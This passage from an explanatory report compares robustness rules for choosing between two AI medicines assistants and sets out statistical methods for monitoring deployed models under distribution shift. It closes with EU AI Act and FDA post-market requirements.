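Published comparisons provide some evidence about whether the choice of method matters. *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) applied info-gap and RDM to the same problem, how to control greenhouse gas emissions when the climate might cross an unknown threshold. Lempert helped develop RDM. The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. They differed in the order of their analytical steps, their treatment of gains and losses, and their use of imprecise information about probabilities.

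Roach, Kapelan and colleagues compared info-gap with robust optimization on a water supply problem to contrast a local measure of robustness with a global one. Info-gap led to more expensive strategies. This suggests that Sniedovich's objection can have practical consequences, although the cheaper strategies were not necessarily better. Neither comparison involved AI models, so both are only indirect evidence about how to choose between assistants.

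### Fragility

A newer method called robust satisficing has almost the same name as Ben-Haim's approach but uses a different measure. Long and colleagues proposed it in 2023. Analysts set a target loss, τ, and calculate the option's fragility, which is the smallest κ for which

loss under Q ≤ τ + κ × d(Q, P), for every distribution Q,

where d is a measure of the distance from the reference distribution, P. The loss may exceed the target after a shift, but only in proportion to the size of the shift. Lower fragility is better.

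If τ is 5% and the distance is the share of unfamiliar requests, X's fragility is 0.95 and Y's is 0.15. With 10% unfamiliar traffic, this guarantees failure rates of at most 14.5% for X and 6.5% for Y. Both guarantees are higher than the worst cases of 12.4% and 5.15%, because a single straight line has to bound the failure rate for shifts of every size.

Fragility partly answers the objection that info-gap is too local, because it accounts for what happens once the requirement is missed. At a requirement of 3.6%, X could withstand 0.9% unfamiliar traffic and Y only 0.6%, so an info-gap analyst would choose X. Beyond those points, however, X's worst-case failure rate rises about six times as fast as Y's. With τ at 3.6%, fragility is 0.96 for X and 0.16 for Y, which favours Y. Fragility still depends on a reference distribution, so a poor estimate of that distribution can distort it too.

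Analysts can also measure the distance by KL divergence. If only the mix of strata can change, fragility is then the value of κ that solves

τ = κ log Σ wᵢe^(fᵢ/κ),

where wᵢ is a stratum's share and fᵢ its failure rate. With τ at 5%, fragility is 5.6 points per nat for X and 3.8 for Y, so Y is again less fragile.

Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, combined several trained models, weighting each to make the combination less fragile in this sense. They report that it outperformed established methods on text classification under artificial changes in the mix of categories and under natural changes over time and between groups. Its advantage was largest under severe shifts. However, the theory covers only changes in how common each category is and assumes that every category already appears in the reference data. It therefore gives no guarantee for entirely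 new kinds of input, such as photographs sent to an assistant tested only on text.

*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares robust satisficing with distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model to minimize the worst loss within a fixed distance of the reference distribution. In the paper's theory and simulations, distributionally robust optimization does better when developers know the size of a shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can do better when they know the direction but greatly underestimate the size.

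They also studied a network of warehouses facing higher demand than planners had expected. When advance orders for stock were fairly cheap, robust satisficing cost less if planners had greatly underestimated the increase in demand. This advantage shrank as advance orders became more expensive, and eventually reversed when planners had overestimated the increase.

A developer planning a regional launch knows that requests in other languages will increase but not by how much. This situation resembles the case in which robust satisficing can do better. Li and colleagues note that reliable learning is generally impossible without some such knowledge of the shift.

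### What each rule needs

*How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015) classifies robustness methods partly by how they generate options and sample possible futures. For a company that already has two candidates, the more important difference between methods is what its analysts must supply. The table assumes that X could fail on every unfamiliar request and Y on at most 20%.

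| Rule | What analysts have to supply | When it favours Y |
|---|---|---|
| Info-gap robustness | An estimate, a family of growing sets and a requirement | The requirement is above 3.66% |
| Maximin | A set of possible shifts | The unfamiliar share could exceed 1% |
| Minimax regret | A set of possible shifts and a full list of options | The unfamiliar share could exceed 2% |
| Lowest expected failure rate | Probabilities for the possible shifts | A 10% unfamiliar share has a probability above 9.9%, and the alternative is none |
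| Robust decision making | A simulation, ranges for its inputs and a standard for success | The standard is 5% and the unfamiliar share ranges up to 10% |
| Fragility | A reference distribution, a distance and a target | The target is above 3.5% |

The six rules agree on Y over a wide range of assumptions, but they aren't independent evidence for it, because they all rely on the claim that Y's filter catches most unfamiliar requests. If Y could also fail on every unfamiliar request, X would be the better choice under every rule, because X fails less often on familiar ones.

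The 20% limit doesn't have to be exact, because at the 5% requirement Y remains more robust than X as long as Y fails on fewer than 67% of unfamiliar requests. The company would probably benefit more from testing whether the filter can meet that standard on requests from new sources than from debating which rule to use.

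## Keeping the pass valid after release

Suppose the company improves assistant X, tests it on 1,000 new requests, and finds 20 failures. The company allows up to 21 failures if it expects at most 2% of traffic to be unfamiliar, so the revised assistant passes. After release, the company can check whether the unfamiliar share is at most 2%.

### When the pass lapses

With 20 failures in 1,000 tests, the exact binomial bound on the true nominal failure rate is 2.89%, at 95% confidence. If the assistant might fail on every unfamiliar request, its robustness at the 5% requirement is (0.05 − 0.0289)/(1 − 0.0289), or about 2.2%. The company can make this limit a condition of the pass, so that the pass lapses if more than 2.2% of real requests are unfamiliar.

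Suppose staff sort a random sample of 500 requests after launch and find that 20 (4%) are unfamiliar. The 95% lower bound on the true share is about 2.7%, so the pass lapses.

The assistant may still be meeting its requirement, but the tests no longer show that its failure rate is below 5%. If its nominal failure rate is 2.0%, its failure rate with 4% unfamiliar traffic could be anywhere from 1.9% to 5.9%.

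The company also has to decide what to do when a sample is inconclusive. In a sample of 500, the lower bound exceeds 2.2% only if at least 17 requests are unfamiliar. To be 95% confident that the share is below 2.2%, the company would have to find no more than five. Any number from six to 16 is inconclusive. The company might keep the pass for storage questions until it has evidence against it, but for children's doses it could reasonably demand evidence that the pass still holds. That takes larger samples, because if the true share were 1.5%, a sample of 500 would provide that evidence only about a quarter of the time.

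Other changes should also end the pass. If the company relied on a limit on the share of requests in other languages, it has to monitor that share too. If a regulator issues a new warning, the affected questions should count as unfamiliar until pharmacists have checked the answers. A change to settings such as quantization or temperature should end the pass immediately, because Doula and Mühlhäuser found that coverage fell after such changes.

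### Sorting the traffic

Sorters should compare new requests with all of last year's logs, not just the 1,000 test cases. About 2% of last year's requests were of kinds that a sample of 1,000 would miss, and the nominal failure rate already allows for them on average. If sorters counted such requests as unfamiliar, the assistant would be almost at its limit on the first day.

The logs used for comparison should stay fixed. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes a problem with methods that compare each new observation with all earlier ones. After a shift, the new observations join the comparison data and soon look normal. Photographs would similarly stop counting as unfamiliar if staff added each week's requests to the logs.

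Sorting errors matter because the limit is low. If sorters mislabelled 2% of familiar requests, they would report an unfamiliar share of 2% even if every request was familiar. If they missed half of the unfamiliar requests, they would report a true share of 4% as 2%. Two people should sort some of the same requests independently, without knowing how close the count is to the limit.

### Checking repeatedly without false alarms

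The company's claim covers six months, so the company might check a new sample every week. If the unfamiliar share were at the limit and each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 26 weeks would be 74%. The Bonferroni correction would fix this, but it would raise the alarm threshold from 17 to 22 unfamiliar requests in a weekly sample of 500.

A sequential test lets the company check as often as it likes and combines evidence from different weeks. A simple version keeps a score that starts at 1. The testers choose a share of unfamiliar requests they want to detect, such as 4%. They then multiply the score by 0.04/0.0217 for each unfamiliar request and by 0.96/0.9783 for each familiar one. As long as the true share is no more than 2.17%, the score does not grow on average, and Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of it ever reaching 20 is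 at most one in 20. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) also uses this inequality.

After 500 requests, of which 20 are unfamiliar, the score is

(0.04/0.0217)²⁰ × (0.96/0.9783)⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 24,

so the test raises an alarm. With 19 unfamiliar requests the score would be about 13, and the company would keep sampling.

This test reacts slowly to late shifts. If only 1% of the first 4,000 requests were unfamiliar, the score would fall almost to zero, and a later rise to 4% would take more than 8,000 requests to detect instead of about 500. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* measured a similar problem in a more sophisticated test, whose typical detection delay grew roughly ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal observations.

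The company could restart the score each month and raise the alarm level to 120, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in six months at or below 5%. If the share were 4% from the start of a month, the test would need about 750 requests on average to raise an alarm.

### Testing for harm

Traffic can change a lot without producing more failures, so Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test whether the failure rate itself has risen. They calculate an upper bound on the failure rate before release and a lower bound on the average failure rate since release. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. It can also use a fixed limit, such as the company's 5%.

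The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, even if traffic keeps changing, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level.

Podkopaev and Ramdas gave distorted images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones. Only moving the digits around in the image consistently did enough harm to raise an alarm, although this distortion probably looks the least serious to a person. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful. A test for any change in the images could have raised an alarm in the harmless cases too.

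Testing for harm can take many more observations than testing for unfamiliar requests. If 4% of requests were unfamiliar and the revised assistant failed on all of them, its failure rate would be 5.9%. Distinguishing this from 5% with a running score would take about 3,500 judged answers on average. At three minutes each, a pharmacist would need about 175 hours to judge them. The company needs only about 500 sorted requests to detect the unfamiliar share, so it should use that share as an early warning and the failure rate to decide how serious the problem is.

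A test of the average since release can also miss a single bad month, so the company should restart this test each month too.

### When verdicts are late or missing

The test is still valid when verdicts arrive late, but it takes longer to detect problems. If its latest verdicts are from two weeks ago, it cannot detect a problem that began yesterday.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human verdicts with many automatic ones. Suppose an automated judge marks 3% of 3,000 answers as failures. On a separate random sample of 200 answers, pharmacists find 12 failures and the judge finds 7, so the judge's rate is 2.5 percentage points too low. Adding 2.5 points to the original 3% gives an estimated failure rate of 5.5%. The method limits false alarms no matter how inaccurate the judge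 is, but an inaccurate judge makes it slower to detect harmful shifts.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice and similar questions. At each step, they had one question with a known answer and 15 without. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate exceeded its limit at step 280. A test that used only the known answers raised an alarm at about step 530. Adding verdicts from GPT-4.1 moved the alarm to about step 450, which shortened the delay after step 280 by roughly a third. These tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would lengthen the delay.

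Other methods need no human verdicts. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes one that trains a second model to estimate the first one's errors. Zhang and colleagues warn that such methods rely on assumptions that are hard to check. In one of their image experiments, a label-free method raised no alarm during the study period, even though the error rate exceeded its limit.

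*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* instead reproduces the observed change in older data with known answers, then tests the model on the altered data. It separates changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the data. In experiments with simulated faults, this generally improved estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would help. For example, if a website update started cutting off the ends of questions, the medicines company could shorten its old test questions in the same way and measure how much worse the model performed.

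### Whether the shift matters to the decision

A higher failure rate doesn't always mean a different choice would be better. *Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) proposes RADAR, a method for testing whether a decision made under old conditions is still close to the best one available.

RADAR first uses the old data and the original decision to infer how the decision-maker weighed competing goals. It then randomly splits the new data in half. It uses one half to find the best alternative under that weighting, and the other to test whether the original decision is worse than this alternative by more than a set tolerance. Separate halves keep the comparison fair, because a decision tends to look unusually good on the data it was fitted to.

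In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues used images of clothing, footwear and accessories to represent demand in a shop that had to divide its capacity among the three groups. The harmless change altered the types of clothing but not the demand for each group. The harmful change altered the best division of capacity but barely affected the cost of the existing one. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm in 50 trials at the largest change reported.

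| What the test looks for | Harmless change | Harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| A better decision (RADAR) | 6% | 68% |
| A change in the average input | 100% | 14% |
| Any change in the inputs | 100% | 66% |
| A higher cost for the existing decision | 6% | 4% |

Zheng and colleagues also applied RADAR to the Atlanta police department's six patrol zones, in place from December 2011 to March 2019. RADAR first raised an alarm in June 2016, whereas a test for changes in the data raised one at every check. The department's new zones reduced workload imbalance by 43%. This supports the claim that a better plan was available, but nobody knows when the old one became inadequate, so the 2016 date is hard to verify.

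The method assumes that its model of the decision-maker's goals is correct. If it raises no alarm, that can mean the decision is still good, the goals are unclear, or there is too little data. Zheng and colleagues leave explicit control of false alarms over repeated checks to future work.

The medicines company could use this kind of test to decide whether to replace one assistant with another, but not to decide whether either is safe. When half of requests are routine and 10% are in other languages, the original versions of X and Y both fail on 5.0% of requests. RADAR would give no reason to switch, even though neither has any margin left.

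### Restricting, recalibrating and retesting

The company should decide before launch what it will do if the pass lapses. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* criticises recent detection methods for not linking alarms to any response procedure.

Restricting the assistant is usually the fastest response. If 15 of the 20 unfamiliar requests were photographs, the company could turn off uploads. That would leave five unfamiliar requests out of 485, and the 95% upper bound on their share would be just under 2.2%. Since the company chose this restriction after seeing the sample, it should confirm the result on a new sample.

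Pharmacists could also judge the assistant's answers to the 20 unfamiliar requests. If they found three failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for such requests would be 34%, and its robustness would rise to 6.7%. That exceeds the 5.8% upper bound on the unfamiliar share, so the company could restore the pass. But each bound has its own chance of being wrong, and the result applies only to the kinds of request in the sample.

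If the assistant uses a confidence threshold to decide when to answer, the company can recalibrate that threshold on judged examples from the new traffic. The company may instead be considering a specific correction, based on an assumed change in how common each outcome is. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* offers a test of whether new data support such a correction, and the test remains valid however often the company checks.

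The company has to retest the assistant after changing it. In Meng's procedure, people review answers with low scores, high risk or large differences between languages, and the confirmed failures become test cases for later versions. These cases show whether old problems have returned, but they can't provide a new nominal failure rate because they aren't a random sample. The company needs new requests drawn from current traffic to estimate that rate.

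### Staged release and referral

Staged release limits how many people a mistake affects before the company notices it. Suppose the service receives 10,000 requests a day. If the company gives the revised assistant to a random 5% of users, the assistant will handle about 500 requests a day. If 4% of requests are unfamiliar and all of those fail, there will be about 20 such failures a day, instead of 400 with a full release.

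A random group of users sends roughly the same share of unfamiliar requests as everyone else, so the company can use it to estimate that share. To reduce the share, the company has to choose which users or features come first, for instance by starting with typed questions in one region. It will then learn little about photographs or other regions. A short trial of either kind can also miss seasonal questions and health scares.

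Delay leads to more bad answers if the new assistant is better than the old one. If the old version fails on 4% of familiar requests and the new one on 2%, keeping 95% of users on the old version causes about 190 extra bad answers a day. Each stage should therefore last only as long as the company needs to collect enough evidence.

Referring unfamiliar requests to a pharmacist reduces the share of them that the assistant answers. Suppose a filter refers four-fifths of unfamiliar requests but also 6% of familiar ones. If 4% of requests were unfamiliar, the assistant would answer only 80 of them a day instead of 400, and its worst-case failure rate would fall from 5.9% to about 2.7%. But pharmacists would have to answer nearly 900 requests a day, which would take about 45 hours at three minutes each.

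The filter would raise the assistant's robustness from 2.2% to 12.3% if it kept catching four-fifths of unfamiliar requests. If the unfamiliar share reached 20%, the pass would lapse even with the filter, and referrals would more than double to about 2,100 a day. The company needs to plan for this extra work, because the queue for a pharmacist would be longest when the assistant was least reliable.

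### What regulators require

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act covers monitoring after an AI system goes on the market. According to the guide *EU AI Act · Article 72*, from Agent Liability EU, providers of high-risk systems must actively collect and review data on how their systems perform in use, and use the results to manage risk. The article sets no failure rate or limit on shift, so providers must choose their own.

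It is unclear when this monitoring duty starts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. But *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, a page by the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, gives 2 August 2026 as the duty's start date for high-risk systems covered by certain EU product laws, including the law on medical devices.

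The same regulation generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market before those dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The provider of a medicines assistant launched in 2026 could therefore have a good argument that the Act's monitoring duty does not yet apply. If the assistant counts as a medical device, however, EU medical device law also imposes monitoring duties.

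Providers may get more detailed instructions. IPEX, an information exchange for parliaments in the EU, lists guidelines on monitoring high-risk systems as in preparation. The Council of the European Union noted that the proposal for the 2026 changes would stop prescribing a harmonised monitoring plan, to give providers more flexibility.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. The law firm Knobbe Martens explains that a plan describes the changes a manufacturer intends to make and how it will assess them. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is not legally enforceable. Another law firm, Ballard Spahr (2025), says that an authorised plan can speed up the release of improvements, provided the manufacturer carries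 them out exactly as planned.

If the medicines assistant were such a device, the company could state in its plan that it will retrain the assistant when unfamiliar requests exceed 2.2%, and release the new version only if it passes the same tests. But a plan can cover only changes that the company foresees, so it might not cover a new feature for reading photographs. A plan also permits changes to a model, but does not by itself require the company to notice when an unchanged model starts to perform worse, as in Kopanitsa's hospital study.

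Most makers of AI-enabled devices did not have one of these plans, according to a study of devices from 2023 to 2025 covered in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* reports that the FDA's priorities for 2026 include new frameworks for evaluating how devices perform in real use, but the agency has not yet published them.
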